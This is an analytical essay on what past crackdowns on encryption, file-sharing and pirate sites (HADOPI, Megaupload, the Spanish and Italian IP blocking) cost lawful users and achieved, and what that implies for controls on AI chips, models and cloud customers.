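# What past crackdowns on general-purpose technologies cost legitimate users, and what that implies for controls on AI

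## How can enforcement against a technology hurt people who did nothing wrong?

Governments and copyright owners have often tried to stop a harmful use of a technology by restricting the technology itself. Over the past few decades they have restricted strong encryption, file-sharing networks, tools for breaking into computers, and software that hides who is paying whom. These restrictions also affected many users who had broken no law. The United States now applies similar restrictions to artificial intelligence, so it is useful to know what harm the earlier ones did and whether they worked.

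Collateral harm is the loss that enforcement imposes on people who were not its target and broke no rule. A restriction that prevents a disaster can be justified even if it causes a good deal of collateral harm. Judging a restriction therefore requires estimating both the harm to bystanders and what the restriction prevented, which is usually harder to estimate.

### Why a rule about a tool reaches everyone who uses it

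For the purposes of enforcement, a general-purpose technology is a tool with many uses, most of them lawful, such as a web host, a cipher or an AI model. Economists use a stricter definition. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, looks for technologies that spread through the whole economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions, and it judges that generative AI appears to do all three. The harm from restricting such a technology is hard to measure, because part of it is the loss of later inventions that nobody went on to build.

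Dual-use is a narrower, legal idea. *Part 730* of the export rules administered by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines a dual-use item as one that has civil applications as well as applications related to the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. In AI policy, people use the term more loosely for anything that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

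A rule that restricts a general-purpose tool applies before anyone knows what a given user will do with it. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes misuse as a chain in which someone acquires a capability and misuses it, the misuse does harm, and others respond. The earlier an intervention comes in that chain, the less information there is to base it on. In the paper's example, a person asks a chatbot for the most effective ways to hack a network. A criminal and a security consultant would type the same words, so a filter that checks only the words must refuse both or answer both. After a break-in, a prosecutor can tell the two apart by what they did, which is partly why societies mostly punish crimes rather than restrict tools.

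Anderljung and Hazell still favour restricting some capabilities. Nobody can sensibly wait until a nuclear weapon is used before responding, and they think something similar holds for AI that designs poisons. In 2021 two researchers reversed the toxicity setting in a drug-discovery program. Within hours the program, running on a 2015 laptop, listed over 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell think the case for restriction is strongest where later remedies fail, the harm is very large and there is a targeted way to intervene. The poison example meets the first two conditions more clearly than the third, because the researchers built their program from public data and software.

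### The forms the cost takes

The most visible harm is overblocking, which *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) defines as cutting off targets that nobody meant to block. Online, it happens largely because strangers share addresses. A network operator may put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single internet address, and *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) traces over 40 percent of traffic to less than 2 percent of active addresses. A service that blocks one of those addresses to stop one abuser can shut out everyone else who uses it. Websites share addresses too, so match-day blocks against pirate football streams in Spain also took down unrelated sites.

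A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear a rule or cannot interpret it. It leaves little trace, so most of the evidence comes from surveys. Philip Luck and Kate Koren of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed American technology exporters in early 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Several firms had stopped pursuing certain sales because they could not predict when a licence would arrive, and a fifth were restructuring their business to avoid particular controlled categories. Luck and Koren gathered 31 usable responses through trade associations that had a stake in the results. The survey is decent evidence that the effect exists, but it is too small and too open to bias to give a reliable estimate of its size.

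Firms that keep operating bear compliance costs. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States, and $274.1 billion worldwide, on financial-crime compliance in 2022. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products and so has no incentive to underestimate these costs.

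Sometimes a supplier complies with a rule by selling a deliberately weakened product, as American software firms did in the 1990s with "export-grade" encryption that was easy to break. An AI developer can similarly weaken a model by removing its knowledge of virology. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) says this might hinder a bioterrorist but may also hinder students and the scientists who fight disease.

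Lawful users may also lose access altogether. Anderljung and Hazell worry about developers shutting academics out of the most advanced models for fear of misuse. That harms other people too, because outsiders can no longer look for the models' faults.

### Why most of the people a check flags are innocent

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 are malicious. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The company runs a check that catches 90 percent of the malicious customers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent ones. The check flags 90 malicious customers and 9,999 innocent ones, so about 99 percent of the people it flags did nothing wrong.

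The cause is the base rate, meaning the share of all customers who are in fact malicious, here 1 in 10,000. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a flagged customer is malicious:

(0.0001 × 0.90) / (0.0001 × 0.90 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.009, or just under 1 percent.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that watches a computer network for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small site that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them from real intrusions. If the software caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 harmless entry in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. At 1 false alarm in 1,000 harmless entries, only about 2 percent would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to check them. The detection rate matters much less. Lowering it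 from 100 to 70 percent, at the lower rate of false alarms, only reduces the share of real alarms from 66 to 58 percent.

Monitoring of AI systems has the same problem. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), misuse is rare in real deployments, so most of what a monitor flags is benign. Test sets contain far more misuse than real services do, so a monitor's precision on a test (the share of its flags that are correct) is a poor guide to how many innocent users it will flag in practice.

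Making the hypothetical check more sensitive would barely help. Even if it caught all 100 malicious customers, 99 percent of the people it flagged would still be innocent. Reducing the rate at which it wrongly flags innocent customers from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would lower that share to about half.

The company could also check fewer customers. Egan and Heim would apply identity checks only to customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) similarly expects such checks to apply to a limited number of entities, mainly large corporations. If the company checked only its 3,000 largest customers, with the same error rates, the outcome would depend on how many of the malicious customers were among them.

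| Customers checked | Malicious among them | Malicious caught | Innocent flagged | Innocent share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 99% |
| 3,000 largest, malice as rare as elsewhere | 0.3 on average | 0.27 | 30 | 99% |
| 3,000 largest, 30 malicious customers among them | 30 | 27 | 30 | 52% |

If malice is as rare among large customers as among small ones, checking only the largest customers flags fewer innocent people, but the innocent share of those flagged stays the same. A small team can telephone 30 flagged customers before it cuts anyone off, whereas a company with 10,000 flags will probably let software decide. But the narrower check also catches almost no malicious customers. It works well only if the harm requires scale, so that large customers are disproportionately likely to be dangerous. Even if 30 of 100 malicious customers are among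 the largest 3,000, the check misses 73, including the 70 below the cut-off, compared with 10 when the company checks everyone.

Whether either version is worth having depends on the stakes. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, weighing the number and value of the uses that a control stops against the number and harm of the misuses. Checking everyone stops 9,999 innocent customers for 90 malicious ones. If a flag ends a customer's use entirely, the check is worthwhile only when the harm done by the average malicious customer is more than 111 times the value the average innocent customer gets. That seems unlikely for petty fraud but is easily true for someone building a pathogen. Checking only the largest 3,000 customers, 30 of them malicious, lowers the break-even figure to about 1.1.

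### What counts as reducing harm

A restriction reduces a harm if less of it occurs in total than would have without the restriction. Agencies rarely report that reduction and tend to report their own activity instead. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 lists about $324 million in penalties for calendar 2025, up from $16 million the year before, and 162 indictments, up from 112. BIS also assured Congress that its controls had kept sensitive items from parties of concern, but the same report describes an indictment accusing three people of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. Penalties can rise because enforcement has improved or because there are more violations to punish.

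Counting the harm itself can also mislead if the harm has moved. Substitution means the target switches to another supplier, tool or route after a control begins. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, a Chinese firm that could not legally buy a restricted American chip could rent time on one from a cloud provider. Displacement means the harm reappears elsewhere, such as on another website or against victims in another country. Delay means the target achieves the same result later, which is valuable if defenders use the time.

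US law required banks to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, but Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the requirement between 1972 and 1985. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports. It also led to more evasion by customers, who could stay under the limit by splitting their money across days and accounts, a practice known as structuring. Judging the rule by the number of reports would have missed this evasion.

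Economists often use a method called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of a restriction from other changes at the time. It compares the change in a group that the restriction covers with the change in a group that it does not. Suppose country A blocks a set of pirate film sites, country B does not, and a cheap legal service opens in both. Over the next year, monthly visits to pirate sites fall from 100,000 to 70,000 in A and from 100,000 to 80,000 in B. The estimated effect of the block is the fall in A minus the fall in B, or 10,000 fewer monthly visits. A simple before-and-after comparison in A would have attributed the full drop of 30,000 to the block.

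The method assumes that A would have followed B's path without the block. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether visits in the two countries moved together beforehand. Displacement is a particular problem. If 5,000 of A's visits now pass through software that makes them appear to come from B, A's count falls by 5,000 and B's rises by 5,000, so the estimated effect grows by 10,000 visits even though piracy has not changed.

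### Export licences and the three AI controls

An export licence is a government's permission to send a listed item to a foreign country or person. Most trade does not need one, since many items are not on the control list and others need a licence only for certain countries. According to BIS's *§ 730.7 License requirements and exceptions*, "a relatively small percentage" of exports under its rules require an application. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, against a statutory benchmark of 90. In the CSIS survey, 56 percent of respondents reported average waits of more than 180 days. Both figures could be right, because about two thirds of the surveyed firms make semiconductors or related products, and an average over all goods can hide longer waits for sensitive ones.

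The law also treats some disclosures inside the country as exports. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A laboratory in California may need a licence before it shows a controlled design to an engineer on a work visa. BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts US permanent residents and research that scientists ordinarily publish. It lists universities and medical firms among the typical users of these licences.

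AI models are hard to classify under this system. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that a model may count as "software" or as "technology", and that states interpret the tests differently. He adds that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters. Brockmann thinks that applying export controls to every transfer of widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

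Three kinds of AI control matter most for comparison with past crackdowns. Chip limits require a licence to export processors above set performance thresholds, as the United States has required for China since October 2022. Model licensing requires developers to get government permission before releasing a model or giving certain people access to it. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require suppliers, such as cloud companies that rent out chips, to identify their customers and watch for misuse.

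Chip limits have an initial advantage because they act at a chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers that a control there reaches most users. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that monitoring AI chips is feasible largely because their manufacture is complex and centralised. A trained model, by contrast, is a file, so anyone with a copy can make another. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) compares this to encryption software, which spread despite American export controls. Chips can't be copied that way, but they leave the chokepoint once they are sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the export rules themselves provide no way to verify who ends up using a chip, detect diversion through third countries, or stop a restricted buyer from renting the same computing power elsewhere.

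## Did enforcement against file-sharing reduce piracy and raise sales?

Copyright enforcement is the best measured of the past crackdowns, because record labels, film studios and web-tracking firms collect detailed data on what people buy and which sites they visit. Enforcement began with lawsuits against file-sharing services. Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy music from each other's computers until record companies sued and a court order forced it offline in 2001. In 2005 the US Supreme Court held that the company behind a later network, Grokster, could be liable for its users' infringement because it had encouraged them. The American record industry also sued individual users, starting in 2003. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) notes that those suits made people share fewer files, but most of the pirated music stayed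 available.

Suing members of the public was expensive and unpopular. Governments and rights holders turned to warning letters, shutting down whole sites, and site blocking. In site blocking, a court or agency orders internet providers to stop their customers from reaching a site that stays online elsewhere. By 2016, more than 25 countries had tried it.

Any of these measures could reduce piracy without raising sales, or raise sales without leading anyone to make more films or music. If a student stops pirating films but can't afford to buy them, the student is worse off and no producer gains. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) makes this point and therefore treats higher sales as the minimum that enforcement must achieve to be worthwhile.

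### Warnings to individuals in France and Sweden

In May 2009 the French parliament passed the HADOPI law, named after the agency it created. When rights holders reported an infringement, the agency emailed a warning to the internet account holder. It sent a second warning by registered letter. After a third infringement within a year, it could refer the case to a criminal court, which could suspend the account for up to a month. The system covered only peer-to-peer networks, where users copy files directly from one another.

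In *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014) compared weekly iTunes sales in France with those in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium, using data from the four largest record labels for July 2008 to May 2011. Sales in France and the other countries followed the same trend until March 2009. After that, French sales averaged 22.5 percent higher for songs and 25 percent higher for albums than expected from sales in the other five countries.

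Sales rose in the spring of 2009, while parliament was still debating the bill. The agency sent its first warnings in September 2010, and by the end of the period studied it had sent no third notices and nobody had been penalized. If the law caused the increase, it did so through publicity rather than punishment.

Critics doubted that the law caused the increase in French iTunes sales. TorrentFreak (2012), a news site about file-sharing, objected that French sales had grown faster before the law than after it, but the method compares France with its neighbours, not with its own past. Techdirt's *iPhone Data Debunks Recording Industry's Report* makes the better objection that iPhone sales could explain the increase. Anything else that raised French demand for iTunes that spring would also look like an effect of the law.

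Danaher and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing genres. Sales rose 30 percent in heavily pirated genres such as rap and 7 percent in rarely pirated genres such as classical and jazz, as one would expect if pirates had started buying. But only two labels supplied genre data, and in the study's more conservative test none of the genre estimates is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. I give the genre comparison little weight and the overall increase somewhat more.

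Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014), in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*, studied piracy itself through an online survey of about 2,000 people in France. In their model, the chance of detection should not affect whether someone starts pirating, because the first detection brings only a warning, but it should make pirates download less. In the survey, people who thought detection likely were no less inclined to pirate and did not download less from the monitored networks. People with many pirate friends tended to switch to direct downloads and other channels that the agency did not monitor. This evidence is not conclusive either, because it depends on people's willingness to admit to piracy.

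The two French results are compatible, since people can buy more songs without pirating fewer. Arnold and colleagues attribute the iTunes increase to public education and better information about legal services, which arrived together with the law. Danaher and colleagues accept that their data can't separate the effect of the education campaign from that of the threat of penalties. Penalties were unlikely in any case, since the agency sent 2.4 million first warnings and only 54 cases had reached legal action by December 2013.

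Sweden's experience suggests that the effect of publicity about enforcement wears off. In April 2009, Sweden adopted a law based on the European directive IPRED that made it easier for rights holders to identify file-sharers. Adermon and Liang (2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and found that music sales rose 36 percent. After six months, with few cases reaching court, sales returned to their earlier level. Enforcement may affect film revenue less than music sales. McKenzie (2017) examined warning laws in six countries and found no increase in box-office revenue.

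### The Megaupload shutdown

Megaupload was a cyberlocker, a service for storing files and sharing links to them. It held 25 petabytes of data and accounted for about 4 percent of the world's internet traffic. On 19 January 2012 the US Justice Department seized its servers, taking both pirated films and lawful users' files offline.

Every country lost Megaupload at once, so there was no unaffected country to compare with. Danaher and Smith instead compared countries by how much each had used it. In December 2011 nearly 17 percent of Spanish internet users visited Megaupload or its sister site, against less than 2 percent of Americans. If the shutdown turned pirates into customers, sales should have risen more in Spain. Weekly digital sales and rentals from three Hollywood studios in 12 countries did rise more where Megaupload had been popular. Danaher and Smith estimate that the shutdown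 increased the studios' digital film revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 percent over the following 18 weeks. The pattern did not recur in the same months a year later, which makes a seasonal explanation less likely. Much of the raw correlation for sales comes from four countries: France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico.

The gain was small in absolute terms. Danaher and Smith put it at 14,800 to 19,000 extra sales and 38,700 to 47,400 extra rentals a week. At average prices of $15 a sale and $4.50 a rental, that is about $400,000 to $500,000 a week. The two sites had about 24 million visitors in those countries in the month before the shutdown, so the studios gained roughly one purchase or rental a month for every hundred former visitors. These figures leave out other studios, DVDs and cinemas, so the full gain was presumably larger. Even if it was several times larger, most former visitors did not start buying.

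Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017) found that the shutdown raised box-office revenue for large films and lowered it for smaller, independent ones. One possible reason is that piracy gave films with little marketing free word of mouth. If so, independent film-makers were among the bystanders the shutdown harmed.

### Why blocking one site did little and blocking many did more

Kino.to, a popular German site that the authorities closed in 2011, only linked to copies of films stored on other sites, and those copies stayed online. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me If You Can*, found that its users moved to other pirate sites, new link sites appeared and legal viewing did not increase. The piracy market became more fragmented, which could make later enforcement harder. People who had never used kino.to but read news of its closure visited pirate sites more often afterwards,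 mainly if the article named alternatives or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk.

Dutch internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, a leading index of files shared over the peer-to-peer system BitTorrent. Poort and colleagues (2014) similarly found that the block brought no lasting fall in total Dutch piracy.

British courts then ordered six internet providers, which together held 98 percent of the market, to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more video sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. Danaher and colleagues used records from a company that tracks volunteers' browsing to compare people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. They also counted visits to virtual private networks (VPNs), which get round a block by making a user appear to be in another country.

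| British block | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to VPN sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site, May 2012 | Rose for torrent sites | Rose | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, November 2013 | Fell for cyberlockers, no fall for torrent sites | Rose | Rose 8% |
| 53 sites, November 2014 | Fell | No clear change | Rose 7–12% |

The percentages apply only to people who had used the blocked sites. The 2014 increase amounts to about one extra viewing session per person every four to six months. The 2014 estimates use data on 24,620 individuals, while the earlier ones use averages for ten groups of users and are less certain. On a stricter statistical test, the 2013 increase in paid streaming falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

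The number of sites blocked matters because users can switch to other sites they know. In an invented example, there are 20 equally popular pirate sites, and each user knows three of them, chosen at random. If a court blocks one site, every user still knows at least two that work. If it blocks ten, only 11 percent of users lose all three of their sites. If it blocks 19, 85 percent do. Those users must then find an unfamiliar site, learn to use it and risk malicious software, and some will decide that a legal subscription is less trouble.

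Danaher and colleagues think it less likely that blocking many sites works by making people afraid of the law. Fear should have reduced visits to both cyberlockers and torrent sites in 2013, but only cyberlocker visits fell. Several of the blocked sites directed people to cyberlockers, so blocking them made films on cyberlockers harder to find but didn't affect torrent users.

However, both the number of sites and the choice of legal services changed between 2012 and 2014. Netflix had arrived in Britain only in January 2012, four months before the Pirate Bay block. Some people who moved to another pirate site that year might have subscribed to a legal service if the choice had been as good as it was in 2014.

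### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

A newer study of Brazil gives this explanation some support. In November 2015 Brazilian police closed MegafilmesHD, a link site with about 60 million visits a month. Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025), in *From Bootleg to Binge*, followed 2,557 internet users for three months on either side of the closure. The site's users visited rival link sites 20 percent more, but they also visited Netflix 6 percent more. The Netflix increase is close to what Britain achieved by blocking 19 sites. Netflix already had an estimated 70 percent or more of Brazil's subscription video market. MegafilmesHD was also unusually hard to replace, because it offered a simple Portuguese interface and films with Portuguese subtitles or dubbing.

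Students and unemployed people were the least likely to take up Netflix after the closure. For them, enforcement mostly removed a free service without creating a sale, the loss Danaher and Smith had warned about in 2014.

Researchers at Chapman University and Carnegie Mellon University have also studied more recent site blocking. They estimate that the 2019 and 2020 blocks in India raised legal viewing by 8.1 percent and 3.1 percent, and that the 2021 blocks in Brazil raised it by 5.2 percent, according to Complete Music Update's *New study says web-blocking drives people from piracy to legit sites* (2024). Some users again moved to pirate sites that remained open. The researchers consider the effect similar to Britain's, even though piracy and legal services had both changed a great deal in the meantime.

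Think tanks draw opposite conclusions from this record. ITIF's *Blocking Access to Foreign Pirate Sites* (2025) urges the US Congress to adopt website blocking, arguing that it increases legal viewing without harming lawful commerce or free expression. In *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation*, Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith (2026) argue that recent European measures impose burdens while arguably falling short of their aim. An increase of 3 to 12 percent among affected users is compatible with either view, and the disagreement is largely about how much harm blocking does to everyone else.

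The newer studies don't settle how long the gains last. The British and Brazilian studies each cover three months after enforcement, and the Megaupload study 18 weeks. Techdirt's *A Tale Of Two Studies* called the duration of the effect a key thing to watch and noted that Megaupload's former users might switch back to piracy if they learned of other free services. Danaher and Smith saw no sign of this in their data but acknowledge it could have happened later.

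### Who paid for the research

Much of the favourable evidence comes from one group of researchers with ties to the industry. Brett Danaher and Michael Smith worked together on the HADOPI, Megaupload, British and MegafilmesHD studies. The last three are part of a Carnegie Mellon research programme that receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the film studios' trade body. Record labels and studios supplied the sales data for the HADOPI and Megaupload studies. The record industry's international body, IFPI, also paid Danaher to present the HADOPI results and write a non-technical version for its internal use.

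The researchers say in the Megaupload paper that the studios had no editorial control, and in the British paper that nobody oversaw the research. Techdirt, a frequent critic of copyright enforcement, called the Megaupload paper's basic method "fairly solid" but complained that the paper did not disclose the MPAA's funding. The published version names the research programme and thanks the studios for their data but, unlike the later papers, does not mention the gifts.

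The group's industry funding is a good reason to want independent replication of its results, but not to dismiss them. The same group reported that blocking The Pirate Bay produced no lasting increase in legal viewing, a result the studios are unlikely to have wanted. Adermon and Liang, working separately in Sweden, also found that enforcement can raise sales for a time. However, the finding that matters most for current policy, that blocking many sites increases legal viewing, comes mainly from the industry-funded group.

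### Streaming services and the supply of new work

Legal services probably moved more people from piracy to paying than enforcement did, although none of these studies compares the two directly. Danaher and colleagues estimate that the 2014 British blocks produced 44,000 to 60,000 additional subscribers to legal streaming services, equal to 2.3 to 3.1 percent of the 1.9 million that Netflix alone gained in Britain between 2014 and 2015. Their regression implies that people who had not used the blocked sites increased their visits to paid services by about 14 percent over the same months, an increase that the blocks did not cause.

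Television networks provided a more direct test of how legal supply affects piracy. *Piracy and Copyright Enforcement Mechanisms* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2013) describes two cases in which one American network changed where it offered its programmes and the others did not. When NBC withdrew its programmes from iTunes in December 2007, piracy of them rose 11 percent relative to other networks' programmes. When ABC put some of its programmes on the streaming service Hulu, piracy of those programmes fell by about 20 percent, without anyone losing access to anything.

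Enforcement and legal supply may also depend on each other. In a 2018 draft of the British study, Danaher, Smith and Telang suggested that blocking works when it covers many sites at once and when legal services are convenient and well developed. When a pirate site closes, its users have a reason to look for something else, and whether they pay depends on what they find and can afford.

It is unknown whether enforcement has led to more films or music. Danaher and colleagues argue that lower sales should, other things being equal, weaken the incentive to create. If lower sales do not have that effect, piracy merely transfers money from creators to audiences. The 2018 draft describes the research on piracy and creative supply as "somewhat inconclusive", and the published version adds that it has no data on how higher profits affect the industry's long-run output. The box-office results after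 the Megaupload shutdown are another reason for caution, because audiences could have less variety if increased revenue goes to large films while independent ones lose money.

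## What did blocking and takedowns do to lawful sites and users?

Research on site blocking measured what pirates and paying viewers did, and mostly left out other internet users. In Britain this may not have mattered much, because the courts ordered blocks of specific pirate sites. But a pirate stream of a football match is worth very little once the match ends, so leagues in Spain and Italy have obtained the power to make providers block internet addresses at short notice. Many unrelated websites share those addresses and can be blocked too.

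### Why blocking an address cuts off unrelated sites

To open a website, a browser looks up the site's numerical IP address in a directory called the domain name system (DNS). It then connects to that address, which several sites may share, and sends the name of the site in a field called the Server Name Indication. An internet provider can block a single site by refusing to look up its name, or by reading the name in the request and cutting the connection. If the provider instead drops all traffic to the address, it blocks every site there.

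Most websites share an IP address with other sites. IPv4 addresses, the older and more common kind, are scarce and expensive, so hosting companies put many customers on one server with one address. *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* (Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 0.2 percent of .com, .net and .org domains have an address to themselves. Among the million most popular domains, the figure is still only 9 percent. The ten most crowded addresses together serve more than 80 million domains, according to Van der Sar's *Study: Growing IP Address Sharing Raises Collateral Damage Risks*, TorrentFreak's account of the same paper. One of the paper's four authors works for Cloudflare, a company repeatedly hit by the blocking of shared addresses, and another used to work there.

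In 2022, Austrian internet providers followed orders to block a few Cloudflare addresses that pirate sites used, and cut their subscribers off from thousands of unrelated websites. Cloudflare runs a content delivery network, which places its servers between a website and its visitors to speed up pages and absorb attacks. Visitors connect to Cloudflare's address instead of the site's own, and thousands of sites can share one address.

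Companies also lease IP addresses and later give them up, but a block stays on an address when its user changes. If a pirate site gives up an address and a hotel's website starts using it, the hotel's website is blocked.

Blocking by name avoids most of these problems, but it is getting harder because a newer technique called Encrypted Client Hello hides the name of the requested site from the internet provider. Van der Sar notes that the technique was cited as an obstacle to such blocking in the Spanish league's court case.

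### Spain's match-day blocks

In December 2024 a commercial court in Barcelona authorised LaLiga, Spain's top football league, and a broadcasting subsidiary of the telecoms company Telefónica to have internet providers block addresses linked to pirate streams during matches. The blocks began in February 2025. A month later the league's president, Javier Tebas, reportedly said that around 3,000 addresses were being blocked every weekend.

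The most thorough measurement is *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* (2026), by the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI). OONI is a non-profit whose volunteers run an app that tries to reach websites from their own connections. It counted an IP address as blocked on a Spanish network in a given hour if the app had tried it at least twice and more than 90 percent of attempts failed, while fewer than 1 percent failed from a control point in Frankfurt. It then looked up 9.2 million domain names to find those that pointed to the blocked addresses.

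Between January and June 2026, blocking during match broadcasts affected 554,507 of those domains at least once. About 90 percent of the affected domains were on Cloudflare. On several networks, blocking 4 to 20 addresses in an hour affected more than 400,000 domains. Squarespace, a website-building service, had 18,592 affected domains behind a single address. Amazon had only 11,647, spread over 4,286 addresses, because it usually gives customers their own addresses.

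The affected sites included several national branches of Amnesty International and UNICEF, the Australian Senate, and Australia's register for people who want to bar themselves from gambling. Few people in Spain would have needed the gambling register, but the affected sites also included the registry for Terraform, a tool programmers use to set up servers, and the home page of the Linux Mint operating system, both of which probably have users there.

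The headline figure needs careful reading, for several reasons:

- It counts domains and not users. Some of the domains may have had no Spanish visitors during a match, while others may have had thousands.
- It includes the pirate sites that the league meant to block.
- It includes partly blocked domains, which have at least one other address that OONI did not find blocked. This probably inflates the count only slightly. On the provider Orange, 92 of the 103 hours with more than 400,000 affected domains were full blocks.
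- OONI began its domain look-ups on 4 May, so it had to assume that domains used the same addresses in January as they did in May.
- OONI puts the affected share at 5.8 percent, but 554,507 out of 9.2 million is 6.0 percent. The difference is too small to matter, and rounding does not explain it.

OONI also reports that providers blocked 7,441 addresses. Of these, 7,334 were blocked on one provider, Digi Mobil, which intercepted connections and presented a false security certificate in place of the website's own. Those addresses account for only 10,759 domains. At least 98 percent of the half a million affected domains came from the other method, failed connections, and mostly from a handful of heavily shared addresses.

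Other limits lower the estimate. OONI can detect blocks only on addresses that volunteers tested, and its look-ups miss any domain outside the list of 9.2 million. Cloudflare paid for part of the work, although OONI says it did the research independently. The data are public. I would be surprised if a better-funded study found that the collateral harm was small.

On most networks, the blocks started shortly before kick-off and ended soon after the match. Telefónica's customers lost access to more than 400,000 domains in at least 144 separate hours, or about 4 percent of the five months. This was a serious nuisance for businesses that trade at weekends, though a tolerable one for hobby sites. *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante* (Bustos, 2026) reports that Olivier Maras, a consultant in the town of Pego, had gone 115 hours without access to his company. In November 2026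 the blocks reached Telefónica's own customer help forum (Van der Sar, *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order*). The forum moved from Cloudflare to Amazon the next day.

### Italy's Piracy Shield

Italy's blocks take effect faster than Spain's and last longer. A law that parliament passed unanimously in July 2023 requires providers to block an address or domain name within 30 minutes of a rights holder's report. Reports go through Piracy Shield, a platform run by the communications regulator, AGCOM. The rights holder uploads evidence, but neither AGCOM nor the provider assesses it before the block takes effect. When the platform launched in early 2024, it had no procedure for removing a block.

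Within a month, a block on one Cloudflare address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. On 19 October 2024 a rights holder reported a Google domain that Google Drive and YouTube depend on, and both services failed for several hours. Some users had trouble into the next day, because DNS servers keep old answers for a while.

AGCOM does not publish the list of blocks and has rejected requests for it under Italy's freedom-of-information rules. *90th Minute* (Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Twente in the Netherlands, therefore started from a list leaked on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers checked it against look-up pages run by AGCOM and an Italian provider, which show the status of one address or name at a time. Of the 10,918 addresses on the list, 10,766 (98.6 percent) were still blocked in June 2025.

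The team then searched DNS records for names that depended on a blocked address or domain but that Piracy Shield had not listed. They found 7,114 and manually checked the 1,931 that still answered. Of these, 510 were sites with no connection to streaming and 617 involved streaming. The team could not classify the other 804. A similar search for sites that blocks had affected earlier found another 665 lawful ones. These figures are minimums because the team could not check sites that had closed by 2025.

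The 617 streaming sites count in favour of address blocking, because if most of them were pirate sites, the blocks stopped hundreds that nobody had reported by name. But 45 percent of the sites the team could classify were lawful, which is a very high error rate for a measure that cuts a site off from an entire country.

Most of the lawful sites belonged to small organisations outside Italy, including hotels and restaurants. Nineteen were Albanian sites on a single address. Of the nine Italian sites, a marketing company's was completely unreachable, while a car mechanic, a nunnery and an accountant each lost one of the two servers that direct visitors to their sites. Domains were affected for about 320 days on average.

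Much of the problem came from blocked IP addresses that passed to new users. At least 451 of them entered the leasing market after they were blocked. A Portuguese hosting company rented an address that Piracy Shield had blocked in February 2024, and the block disrupted 325 of its domains for 16 days that May. The company noticed only when its email to Italian customers stopped arriving. It asked for a new address and never learned why the old one had failed.

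Spain's figure of half a million domains is not directly comparable with Italy's much smaller one, because they count different things. For Spain, OONI counted every domain that pointed to a blocked address, whereas for Italy, Sommese and colleagues counted only live websites that a person had checked and judged unrelated to streaming. Nobody has applied the same test to both countries.

### Time limits and secret lists

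Limiting blocks to set times greatly reduces the downtime for each affected site. The average affected domain in Italy was blocked for about 7,680 hours, compared with a few hundred at most for a site on Telefónica's network that went down only during matches. But a short block on an address shared by many sites can do as much total damage as a long block on an address with few. If blocking during a two-hour match takes down 400,000 domains in Spain, the loss is 800,000 domain-hours, about the same as blocking 104 domains for the Italian average.

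A French case shows that even a blocking order with a time limit needs someone to remove stale entries. In May 2026 a Paris court ordered DNS services to block six domains that streamed pirated tennis. By late October the list had grown to 118, and Van der Sar's *Inside a French Piracy Blocklist* found no sign that anyone had removed a domain. Two had expired, so TorrentFreak registered them and put up a page saying they offered no streams. Google's DNS service kept blocking at least one of them in France. The order was due to end with the tennis season on 14 November, which limits the harm. Quad9, a DNS service that had not blocked the domains and faced a daily penalty, announced that it would stop serving French users.

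| | Spain, football | Italy, Piracy Shield | France, tennis order |
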